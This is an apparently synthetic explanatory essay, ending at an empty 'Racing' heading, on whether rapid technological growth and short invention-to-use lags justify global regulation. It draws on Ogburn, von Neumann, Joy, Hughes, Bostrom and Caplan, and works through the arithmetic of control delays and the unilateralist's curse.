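# Exponential Technological Growth and the Short Lag from Invention to Use as Grounds for Global Regulation

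## The argument, its terms and its arithmetic

The argument from technological acceleration to global regulation runs roughly as follows. Technical capability compounds, new discoveries are soon put to use, and law and politics move more slowly. A powerful technology can therefore do serious harm before any government has rules for it. Because one country's rules do not bind another, all the states able to build such technology need to coordinate oversight of its development. The mathematician John von Neumann took up the problem in a 1955 essay, and later writers have applied the argument to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and, now most often, artificial intelligence (AI), though its component ideas are older than any of these. The argument depends on two quantities that people can at least try to measure, a growth rate and a delay, and on several judgments that measurement cannot settle.

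### Terms

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage per unit of time. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is then also constant. Savings at 7 percent interest double about every ten years, whether the balance is a hundred dollars or a million. Exponential growth can be slow, as it is at 1 percent a year, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means "fast".

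Economists, following Joseph Schumpeter, usually divide the life of a new technology into three stages. *Technological Change and the Environment* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2001) defines invention as the first development of a new product or process, innovation as its arrival on the market, and diffusion as its gradual adoption by firms and individuals. Most inventions never reach the market. But a state can use a bomb that was never sold, so this report uses the broader term "application" for the first practical use of a discovery, commercial or otherwise. The invention-to-application lag is the time from the discovery, or the first working demonstration, to that first use, and does not include the diffusion that follows.

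Real technologies are messier than this. Kline and Rosenberg warn in *An Overview of Innovation* that models of innovation as a smooth, linear process badly misdescribe its causes. A technology often has several plausible dates of invention, and the choice among them can change the measured lag by decades.

The control delay is the time from the first credible warning about a technology to a rule in force, so a summit, report or bill does not end it. The pacing problem is the claim that law and institutions change more slowly than the technologies they govern. Part of the explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to change once firms, armies and households depend on it.

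### What global regulation can mean

Global regulation means rules on developing or using a technology that bind all states able to develop it, with some means of checking compliance. The lightest rules require states to report accidents, large projects or test results to one another. States can go further and agree on common standards, which each then writes into its own law. Under licensing, nobody may build or run anything above a set threshold without a permit, which can carry conditions. Under inspection, outsiders visit the laboratory, factory or data centre to compare what is there with what the owner declared; this is one form of what diplomats call verification. States can also cap the amount or speed of development, and the strictest rules ban a technology outright. Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology or not to pursue the knowledge behind it. It may take the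 form of a treaty, but a group of scientists can also decide to stop.

None of these requires a world government, but their burdens differ enormously. A reporting duty occupies a few officials. A ban on something with profitable civilian uses may eliminate whole industries, and it needs inspectors who can find violators with strong reasons to hide. Much of the dispute over "global regulation" arises because one side is thinking of incident reports and the other is thinking of a world police force.

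### From Adams to Toffler

*A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in the autobiography of the American historian Henry Adams, makes an early version of the growth claim. Adams used coal as his measure and estimated that world output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he took a modern ocean steamer of 30,000 horsepower, halved the figure for each decade back from 1905 and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought close enough. He admitted that he had largely chosen his own rates for earlier centuries. He also wrote that bombs, which made him nervous near any official in Paris, would double in force and number every ten years at the current rate. He thought another generation of such growth would require "a new social mind", but he did not propose a way to produce one.

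The idea of a lag in institutions got its name in 1922, when the American sociologist William Ogburn described "cultural lag": material conditions change first, and the laws and customs that suited the old conditions survive into the new ones. Ogburn believed in compounding as well. As Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, recounts, he likened the growth of invention to compound interest, because each invention combines earlier ones and the product joins the stock. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* gives the underlying reason: the larger the stock, the more new combinations are possible. (Possible combinations are cheap, of course. How many are worth making is another matter.)

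Ogburn's main test was the American law on industrial accidents. Under the old law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue, and usually lost if he or a fellow worker had been careless. Ogburn judged from the growth of railways, coal and iron that this law had become inadequate between 1850 and 1870. The industrial states did not have compensation laws until about 1915, so the lag was roughly half a century. He estimated that accidents killed some 300,000 men in industrial occupations between 1870 and 1910, by applying the death rate of his own day to earlier workforces.

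The end of that lag is easy to date because laws are dated, but the start depends on a judgement about when the law *ought* to have changed. Critics attacked the concept for this kind of subjectivity, as *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records, and it eventually lost its standing, apart from a brief revival when atomic power arrived. The control delay has some of the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which warning was the first credible one.

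Ogburn also estimated in 1933, with his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan, that the median invention took 33 years to become ready for commerce. Godin quotes Ogburn's conclusion, from a 1937 government report, that the interval was slow enough "to permit time for study and planning". On this view, a long lag is a warning period that gives society a generation to prepare.

The economist Wassily Leontief cast doubt on that in 1952. He wrote that the steam engine had needed nearly a hundred years to establish itself in industry, electric power less than fifty and the internal combustion engine thirty, while the vacuum tube had reached nearly all American homes within fifteen years of its invention. He added that the delay between pure science and engineering, which by common reckoning had once been about twenty years, was now often five and sometimes one or two. The examples are striking but imprecise.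 Presence in almost every home is an advanced stage of diffusion, well past first use, and four hand-picked technologies are too few to establish a general trend.

Alvin Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), combined these ideas into a feedback loop. An idea is put to practical use, the use spreads through society, and its spread helps to generate new ideas. As each step takes less time, the whole cycle speeds up. The book cites a study by Frank Lynn of twenty major innovations, in which the average time from discovery to useful technology had fallen by more than 60 percent since the start of the century. It also cites Robert Young's finding that household appliances introduced before 1920 took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, compared with eight years for a group introduced between 1939 and 1959. Toffler's remedy was political but mostly domestic. He proposed agencies to screen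 major technologies before release, an ombudsman able to sue for damages, and power to delay or even ban an innovation. He wanted these controls to be as decentralised as possible, and his model was a proposed assessment board inside the United States federal government. A reader could accept nearly all the book's claims about acceleration without concluding that a treaty is needed.

### Six premises

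To get from acceleration to global rules, the argument needs six premises.

1. Technical capability compounds.
2. Discoveries reach practical use quickly.
3. Social control, through law, institutions and treaties, comes more slowly.
4. Some of the resulting harms are beyond correction afterwards.
5. One unregulated country is enough to cause them.
6. Global rules can work, at an acceptable cost.

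Exponential growth and rapid adoption by themselves provide very little support for global regulation. In Young's figures, a group of appliances that included television reached peak production in an average of eight years. Even if television sets had also improved by a constant percentage every year, nobody would have concluded that they needed an international inspectorate.

Slow social control makes a problem worse, but does not make it global. In Ogburn's example, workers' compensation, Germany and Austria passed laws in the 1880s, Britain and France in the 1890s, and the American states mostly after 1910. Each government could act alone because a German worker's claim to compensation did not depend on American law. The American delay probably led to many deaths, but the states ended it through ordinary legislation, with foreign laws to copy.

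If a technology could do irreversible harm, a society has to regulate it in advance, rather than wait, watch and amend. Toffler illustrated this with two water projects. Egypt's Aswan Dam might fill the soil along the Nile with salt, but slowly enough for engineers to notice and respond. A scheme then under discussion to flood the interior of Brazil would act too suddenly for that, so nobody should attempt it until adequate monitoring and emergency measures were available. This is a good argument for a ban in advance, but it does not show that regulation must be global, because Brazil could have imposed the ban by itself.

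The argument uses its fifth premise to justify making regulation global. If a pathogen that escapes from any one laboratory can reach every country, a careful state's rules protect it only against its own laboratories. Worse, the careful state may give up the benefits of a dual-use technology, one with both beneficial and destructive uses, while a careless neighbour gains them. National regulation then fails even where governments are competent and act quickly.

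Even a danger of this kind does not show that a global rule would help. A treaty might be unenforceable, block useful work, or give dangerous powers to whoever runs it. The last two premises are also in tension, which advocates tend to overlook. If one defector is enough to cause a catastrophe, regulation has to be global, but it also has to meet a higher standard, because rules that 95 percent of states obey may do little more than delay the catastrophe.

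The premises also help sort the objections. People who call global regulation unnecessary usually deny that the harms are irreversible or that a single country could cause them, while those who call it unrealistic reject the sixth premise and may accept the rest.

### The arithmetic

Let D be a capability's doubling time and L the control delay, both in months. After t months the capability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D), so during the control delay it grows by a factor of

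**2^(L/D)**

The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force. A capability that improves by 25 percent a year doubles in just over 37 months, so it would grow 2.1-fold during such a delay. With a doubling time of nine months, which is Epoch AI's estimate for newly added AI computing capacity, there would be almost four and a half doublings, or about 22-fold growth. Lawmakers would still recognise the technology after the slower growth, but after the faster growth their rules may apply to something that no longer exists.

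| Control delay | Growth at 25% a year | Growth at a nine-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 1.5-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 40 months | 2.1-fold | 22-fold |
| 120 months | 9.3-fold | about 10,300-fold |

The growth factor depends only on the ratio of L to D. Halving the delay has the same effect as doubling the doubling time: either one reduces the growth factor to its square root. Faster lawmaking and slower development are therefore interchangeable in this formula, though politically they are very different demands. Shortening the delay also helps much more when growth is fast. Cutting it from 40 months to 20 lowers the growth factor from 22 to 4.7 for the fast technology, but only from 2.1 to 1.5 for the slow one, which seems too small a gain to justify a severe political conflict.

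The bottom right-hand figure is doubtful because it depends on more than thirteen doublings in a row at an unchanged pace, and growth rates change. The same computing series grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Small errors in the exponent also produce large errors in the answer. Toffler calculated that an economy doubling every fifteen years would multiply by 32 in a seventy-year life, but he had rounded the number of doublings up to five, and the unrounded answer is about 25.

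The formula gives the growth during the control delay, L. Whether anyone is using the technology during that time depends on the invention-to-application lag, A. If A is shorter than L, people use the technology without control for L − A. With a 40-month control delay and a 12-month lag, uncontrolled use lasts 28 months, and at a nine-month doubling time the capability grows almost ninefold between first use and the first rule. With the 33-year median lag that Ogburn and Gilfillan found, the rule would be in place decades before the product appeared.

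Growth therefore determines how large the problem becomes, while the lag determines whether harm can occur before regulation takes effect. A weapon that never improves can still do great damage in 28 unregulated months. A capability that grows 22-fold inside a laboratory poses a much smaller problem for regulators if it doesn't leak and the rules are in force before anyone takes it out.

Subtracting A from L assumes that both periods start on the same date, but A runs from the discovery and L from the first credible warning, which may come earlier or later. If the warning comes W months after the discovery, uncontrolled use lasts W + L − A months. A warning two years late therefore extends the gap from 28 months to 52. If the warning precedes the discovery, W is negative, and each month of foresight shortens the gap as much as a month of faster legislation would. Even for the AI Act, 40 months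 is on the low side for L, because the count starts at the proposal and credible warnings came earlier.

Some technologies do little harm at first use and cause problems only as they spread. One car in a city has no particular social effect, as Ogburn remarked, but tens of thousands create a traffic problem. Lawmakers have extra time to act while such technologies spread. They don't have that extra time with a nuclear weapon or an engineered pathogen, since a single use may cause all the harm. The argument for acting early is strongest for technologies that can do serious harm before they spread, and the many statistics about how fast consumer products spread have little bearing on those cases.

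### Danger and defence

The formula measures capability, and more capability does not necessarily mean more danger. Jaffe and colleagues point out that new technologies may add to pollution or replace a dirtier process. The result depends on how people use them. A more efficient engine cuts emissions per mile, but if people drive more because driving costs less, some or all of that reduction is lost.

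Figures from Adams and Ogburn show that capability and harm can grow at very different rates. At Adams's rate, world coal output rose eightfold between 1870 and 1900. Over the same period, the number of American men in manufacturing, mining, trade and transport, the group Ogburn used to estimate accidents, rose from about 3.5 million to 10 million, a little less than threefold. The comparison is rough, since it sets the world against one country and accident rates may have changed as well. Still, anyone who had used coal output to estimate the growth in danger to workers would probably have greatly overestimated it. A measure of capability can also underestimate the growth in danger. If a weapon works only above some threshold, the first nine tenths of the required capability may produce no danger and the last tenth all of it. A 22-fold increase could therefore leave the risk unchanged or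 create a new one, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

Short lags speed up defences as well. If researchers can turn a discovery into a weapon within a year, others may be able to turn one into a vaccine, a detector or a software patch just as fast, without waiting for a treaty to come into force. People may therefore have some protection during the period L − A, even though it has no rules. The argument holds only if attacks develop faster than defences as well as law. There is some reason to expect this in the worst cases, because an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, whereas a vaccine or a patch protects a population only after it is widely used. How long that takes depends on the technology. One company may be able to install a patch on every machine overnight, while a vaccine may need cold storage and billions of people willing to take it.

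## Von Neumann, Joy, Hughes and Bostrom on what should be done

Between 1955 and 2019, four writers broadly agreed that new technology creates dangers that cross borders and develop faster than governments can respond, but they disagreed about the remedy. John von Neumann expected bans to fail and recommended patient, case-by-case judgement. The software engineer Bill Joy wanted the world to give up certain lines of research. James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, argued for international agencies with real enforcement powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the drastic measures it would take to survive the worst technologies people might invent, but stopped short of recommending them.

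### Von Neumann's case against bans

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a June 1955 essay in *Fortune*, von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had mostly made human activities larger in scale rather than faster. Human reaction times and habits fix how long many activities take, so cheaper energy and quicker communications let people run larger operations in the same time. Firms, armies and states spread over wider areas. While there was still room to expand, this growth absorbed the tensions that technology created, which von Neumann regarded as a safety margin. By the middle of the century, operations were approaching the size of the planet, and the margin was running out.

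This is an argument about scale more than speed, and it supports the premise that one unregulated country can endanger the rest. Von Neumann thought the coming technologies would produce effects that anyone could project from one point on Earth to any other. On defence, he argued that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a serious defeat. In 1955, he feared, a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

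His forecasts were mixed. He wrote that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world, decades before most politicians had heard of the problem. He also expected that energy might be free within a few decades, like unmetered air, and that people would soon control the climate deliberately. Neither has happened. (States later banned hostile weather modification by treaty, before anyone could do it on the scale he imagined.)

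Von Neumann called the prohibition of particular technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that permanently stopping one dangerous branch would eventually mean stopping them all. Useful and harmful techniques are also too closely related to separate. Governments had worked hard to keep military science separate from open science, but von Neumann, who sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the separation lasted perhaps five years. Since the forbidden techniques would have military value, whoever broke a ban would gain an advantage, so the ban would need worldwide enforcement. But nations could create an authority able to enforce it only after settling the conflicts that made the authority necessary. He also doubted that an industrial civilisation would accept such restraint before the feared disasters had happened.

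The point about authority is the most damaging to global regulation, because it applies to licences and inspections as well as to bans. But it seems too strong, since states have signed arms treaties with inspections while still rivals, including the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Von Neumann was thinking of suppressing a technology completely and permanently, which may well be as difficult as he believed.

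Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he did not count on it, since the revulsion that followed the First World War had failed to prevent the Second. He thought the remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He believed new political institutions would be necessary, but he expected most early proposals for them to be wrong, as early guesses about the political effects of technology usually had been.

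This advice suits dangers that give people a chance to correct their mistakes, but it is much less comforting when a single mistake is fatal. Suppose that governments have a 99 percent chance each year of avoiding a fatal decision. Over seventy years, roughly the time since von Neumann wrote, their chance of avoiding one is 0.99^70, or just under half. The 99 percent is only an illustration, but small yearly risks add up whatever the exact figure, so governments' judgement has to be almost perfect. Von Neumann answered that humanity had been through similar tests before and seemed to have a talent for surviving them.

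### Self-replication and relinquishment

Forty-five years later, Joy (2000) recommended something close to what von Neumann had ruled out. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, dealt with genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules).

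He thought these differed from nuclear weapons in two ways. An engineered organism or a self-copying machine can multiply after its release, whereas a bomb explodes once. Building an atomic bomb had also required scarce materials and closely guarded information, while knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies. Individuals and small groups could then do what only states had been able to do.

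Joy's argument involves exponential growth in both computing power and the number of replicators. He expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day by 2030, which is about twenty doublings in thirty years. If a replicator copied itself every hour, one would become more than a million in twenty hours, even if nobody improved the design. Replication matters more to Joy's argument because it can turn a small accident into a large one before any authority has time to meet.

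*Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) cites work by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas on self-replicating machines that escape and eat living matter. One estimate was that they would consume all life on Earth in about a week. But Freitas also found that they would probably starve, overheat or spread slowly enough for people to respond. Joy thought the technology for such machines would quite likely arrive within twenty years, and 2020 passed without it. His date for intelligent machines, around 2030, looks far more plausible now than it did when he wrote.

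Joy considered relinquishment the only realistic alternative, but he wanted people to give up "certain kinds of knowledge", not all of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He approved, for example, of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, provided that its developers took proper care. He did not list which kinds of knowledge people should give up. This is a serious gap, because what people would lose through relinquishment depends almost entirely on what is on the list.

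Joy expected the new technologies to be harder to police than nuclear technology, which had divided reasonably well into commercial and military uses and whose tests inspectors could detect by their radioactivity. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and a dangerous experiment might look much like a legitimate one. He therefore thought verification would have to reach into corporate laboratories and computer networks, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

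Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned into an international commitment. It is a poor model for a verification regime because, as Hughes points out, the convention had no means of investigating violations, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing.

The reasoning behind the American decision to give up biological weapons supports relinquishment better than the treaty does. On Joy's account, the United States realised that the weapons would take an enormous effort to create but that others could then copy them easily, so it would be safer never to create them. A country that reasons this way has a motive to stop even when a rival is cheating, so some relinquishment is possible without a world authority. But the motive exists only where a country fears the copies more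 than it wants the original, which is true of few profitable technologies.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. But Hughes recounts that in 2005 he and Joy jointly condemned publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus online, and called for international agreements by scientific organisations to limit such publications. Kurzweil could therefore accept restrictions on specific dangerous information while rejecting them for a whole field.

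### Hughes's case for regulation with enforcement

Hughes agreed with Joy that the dangers were real, and thought that even a low probability of such a large catastrophe deserved serious attention. But he rejected Joy's remedy as impossible and unwise. He argued that states had never managed to ban a dual-use technology completely, because too many of them wanted its benefits. After 1945 there was not enough political support for a ban on nuclear weapons, and the spread of nuclear power meant that any controls had to permit peaceful reactors while discouraging bombs.

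A ban could also make people less safe. Researchers developing a vaccine against smallpox or Ebola need to work with the pathogen before an attack. A ban could stop them while a state or group that ignored it kept working. New technology may also be the best protection against natural epidemics and asteroids. Hughes suggested that, over several decades, renouncing technology might be riskier than developing it.

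These are good arguments against forbidding all work in a field. They are weaker against Joy, who asked for limits on particular kinds of knowledge. Hughes himself wanted authorities to review some research before publication and remove dangerous details, so in practice he and Joy disagreed mainly about how much to forbid.

Hughes also thought voluntary codes and national rules would be inadequate, although they might gain time. He proposed international agreements backed by agencies that could inspect laboratories, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. For biology, he took up the geneticist George Church's scheme for controlling machines that make DNA to order. Manufacturers would fit each machine with an electronic locator, program it to refuse dangerous sequences, sell it only to approved laboratories and register it with an international authority. For nanotechnology,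 he cited a proposal to use satellites to look for heat from runaway replicators.

He admitted that inspection was becoming harder, since dangerous biological research needs far less space than a bomb programme. He thought the idea of a facility was completely irrelevant to AI research. That view was reasonable in 2007 but is much less plausible now, because training the most capable systems takes very large data centres, although copying a finished system is still easy.

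The greater difficulty is that much of Hughes's own evidence counts against his plan. He reports that the United States and Russia refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear sites in the 1990s, that international food standards were voluntary, and that United Nations members would not create a force able to uphold world law. This history shows that bans are hard to achieve, but so are the inspection and enforcement his plan depends on.

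Hughes is wrong that the United States withdrew from the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, but the country remained a party to the convention. The rejection still supports his general point, because the United States was willing to keep a promise not to make biological weapons but not to open its biodefence and commercial laboratories to foreign inspectors.

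Hughes acknowledged that the politics would be difficult. He compared the task with attempts to create a supranational authority in 1947, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had collapsed when conventional wisdom expected the Cold War to last. He concluded that "we really have no other choice". Even if that were true, it would show only that a great deal depends on whether enforcement can work.

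### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a ball cannot be put back once drawn.

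Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining a different history of physics. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are expensive and difficult to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method. Governments could not confiscate all the world's glass. Many cities would be destroyed by extortionists, nihilists or people who just wanted to see what would happen.

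Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people change today's political conditions. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Under these conditions, police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and states have no dependable way to cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

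The hypothesis does not require exponential growth. A slower rate of invention would only postpone the black ball, if there is one. The required response depends on how the technology does its damage, and Bostrom distinguishes four cases.

| Type | How the damage happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Near-perfect policing in every country |
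| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon | Nuclear forces that cannot survive a first strike | An authority or agreement that binds those states |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Rules that bind every state, with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A technology that seems worth the risk has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

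Type 1 requires the most extreme response. In a world of eight billion people, one person in a million is 8,000 people, and the threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Reducing their number would help little. We do not know how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with an unknown technology, so Bostrom suggests treating each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving their number lowers it by only log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, of a power of ten. That is a tenth of the range if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, and a twentieth if it covers six. This is consistent with his estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the Type 1 risk by 5 or 10 percent.

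Bostrom's solution is "preventive policing", which means catching people as they prepare to do harm. In the most intensive version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the doubtful cases. At $140 per person, this would cost about a trillion dollars a year, which he puts at less than 1 percent of world output. The policing has to be universal, since a country that refused it to protect privacy would endanger everyone else.

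Bostrom's argument about timing is the closest of the four to the arithmetic of control delay. A scientific paper and a clever blog post could open a Type 1 vulnerability within days, so the invention-to-application lag in the formula might be close to zero. Treaties can take decades to negotiate and a surveillance system would take years to build, so governments that waited for a specific danger to appear might be too late. The institutions would have to exist beforehand, and people would have to fund them and give up some liberty without knowing whether they were necessary.

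Bostrom did not recommend this programme outright. He called the truth of the hypothesis an open question, said almost nothing about the disadvantages of his remedies, and claimed only to have found one reason in their favour. He wrote that the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, but he gave no probability. His practical suggestions are much milder. One, which is close to Church's, is that a few closely monitored companies could supply DNA as a service, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. His case for the more drastic measures applies only to someone who wants protection against every possible black ball, including those nobody can yet describe.

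### The danger of tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a regulator strong enough to shut down any laboratory on Earth could probably silence its critics too. He made the argument in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. In his summary on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He feared that exaggerated warnings of doom would be used to justify world government, and that unification might be a greater threat than the dangers that prompted it.

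Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping allowed relatively normal life to resume after Mao's. Free countries abroad also threatened these regimes, either as enemies or as examples of a better life. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a world government would have no such rivals, and could therefore last longer and be more oppressive than any regime so far. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that the victims of such a government could not escape by moving abroad.

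Caplan acknowledged that his 5 percent is a guess and wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. The figure also covers every route to a totalitarian world, so it does not measure how much a particular treaty would add to the risk. The mechanism he describes is more persuasive than the number. If competition between states helps to end tyranny, removing it takes away a safeguard that would be hard to replace.

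Hughes (2008) answered this sort of objection in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a talk to people who study catastrophic risks. He asked them to stop indulging a fear of "hypothetical totalitarianism" in a world that could not stop mass killing in Darfur or find $2 billion for sanitation. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks world tyranny is close, but a weaker one to Caplan, who worried about what happens if the institutions become strong. Hughes wanted to strengthen them with a standing United Nations army and a more aggressive international police. He also estimated that a quarter to a half of humanity lived under authoritarian governments, all of which would need seats in a truly representative world body. At present, the institutional weakness he deplored is a large part of the protection against abuse.

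Bostrom conceded that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He suggested building surveillance systems that work only with the consent of several independent parties and show each official no more than the task requires. He also argued that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a cruder one from being built in panic after an attack. Both ideas are plausible, though he left open how well such safeguards would work. He also accepted that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower imposing order on everybody else could be enough, which is a very clear example of the danger that critics like Caplan see.

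The strength of the objection depends on what the regulator has to do. An agency that registers DNA machines or collects accident reports has little power to oppress anyone. Inspectors who visit the few states able to build a certain weapon need access to a limited number of sites, but have no reason to monitor ordinary citizens. A system that watches every person on Earth could much more easily be used to oppress them. A danger that any one defector could unleash makes the strongest case for global rules, but it also requires the strictest enforcement and so carries the greatest risk of tyranny.

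### Building the defences first

Having a defence ready before the weapon arrives may make it possible to avoid such powers. Bostrom calls for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He advises against work on laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and favours disease monitoring and better air filters. The principle makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order in which they invent things still matters.

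Von Neumann's objection to bans seems to apply to differential development as well, since nobody can selectively slow harmful techniques without being able to separate them from useful ones. *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets him as believing that differential development is doomed, and he did write that attempts to find "automatically safe channels" for progress would end in frustration. But he was mostly arguing against the possibility of a lasting separation, while Bostrom's proposal requires only some advance clues about which technologies are dangerous and a delay long enough to prepare.

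A temporary delay can make a large difference. In the earlier example, people used a technology for 28 months before any rules took effect. If secrecy or restraint delayed its use by five years, the period von Neumann allowed for classified research, the rules would take effect 32 months before anyone used the technology. This assumes that governments start work as early as they would have without the delay and do not relax because the danger seems further away. It also assumes that commercial laboratories could keep secrets as well as the weapons laboratories of the 1950s did, which is doubtful.

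Joy doubted that defences would work at all. He considered a proposal for tiny machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, like an immune system. He argued that nothing could guarantee that they would not attack living things. He extended this conclusion to robotics and genetic engineering, where he expected the side effects of developing shields to be at least as dangerous as the original technologies, but he gave little evidence for this. Air filters do not attack the people they protect, and the side effects of vaccines do not usually threaten the biosphere. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another post on the same forum, one commenter observed that very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop a biological black ball without mass surveillance.

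That seems right for some pathogens, if the defence reaches people in time. In a talk on atomic warfare, von Neumann warned that having an answer to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks would not be enough, because the defender would have to counter them almost the instant they occurred. Some weapons may never have an adequate answer. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, and he accepts that differential development cannot solve a problem in which attack is permanently easier than defence.

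Another obstacle, Hughes observed, is that companies have little financial reason to develop products against a hypothetical apocalypse. Even a multibillion-dollar American programme to buy treatments for biological attacks had failed to attract the pharmaceutical firms, which doubted that sales to government stockpiles would be profitable enough. He proposed taxing companies that profit from potentially catastrophic technologies and spending the revenue on research into safer designs and protective measures.

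A single country could adopt that tax now. It could also fund vaccines, filters and outbreak monitoring, and other countries would benefit without having to agree to anything. But a country that slows dangerous research alone may just let a less careful one take the lead. Differential development therefore reduces the need for global rules where a good defence is possible, but doesn't change it much where the only protection is for everyone to hold back.

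## Mathematical models of racing, growth and slower adoption

When the only protection is for everyone to hold back, the risk depends heavily on how many people could cause harm. Suppose 100 laboratories could each release something harmful, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them hold back is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one release is about 63 percent. Economists and philosophers have built models on this kind of reasoning to study whether one country's caution can work if other countries are not cautious, and whether slower development does more good than harm.

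### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation does not require anyone to be selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N actors who all want what is best for the world. Each estimates the value of some initiative, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors. If the initiative is actually harmful, and each actor has a probability p of misjudging it, the probability that somebody goes ahead is

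**1 − (1 − p)^N**

The most optimistic actor in effect decides for everyone, and that actor tends to overestimate the value more as the number of actors grows. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single actor goes ahead about 16 percent of the time, but with four actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, something many other people could have done.

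The 63 percent figure depends heavily on the laboratories making their decisions independently. If all 100 rely on the same mistaken safety study, they will tend to err together, and the chance of a release could be much closer to 1 percent. The benefit of a treaty also depends on which laboratories it covers, and states that refuse to join are unlikely to be a random sample. If each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of a release, a treaty that stopped 95 of them would cut the total risk from 63 percent to about 5 percent. But if 95 laboratories would never release anything and the other five have a 20 percent chance each, the average is still 1 percent and the total risk is 67 percent. A treaty signed only by the careful 95 would not reduce that risk.

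The right value of N is uncertain too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth. Most of them probably had no realistic chance of building it.

Well-meaning actors can reduce the problem without a regulator by requiring a higher estimated benefit before they act, though this will not restrain someone who wants to do harm. Under the assumptions of Bostrom and colleagues, each of two actors should go ahead only if its own estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

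The same formula also gives the chance that a veto blocks global regulation. If a treaty needs all of 100 states to ratify it, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 63 percent chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same curse in reverse. Negotiators can avoid the problem by letting a treaty take effect without unanimity, but then some states may stay outside it.

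### Racing

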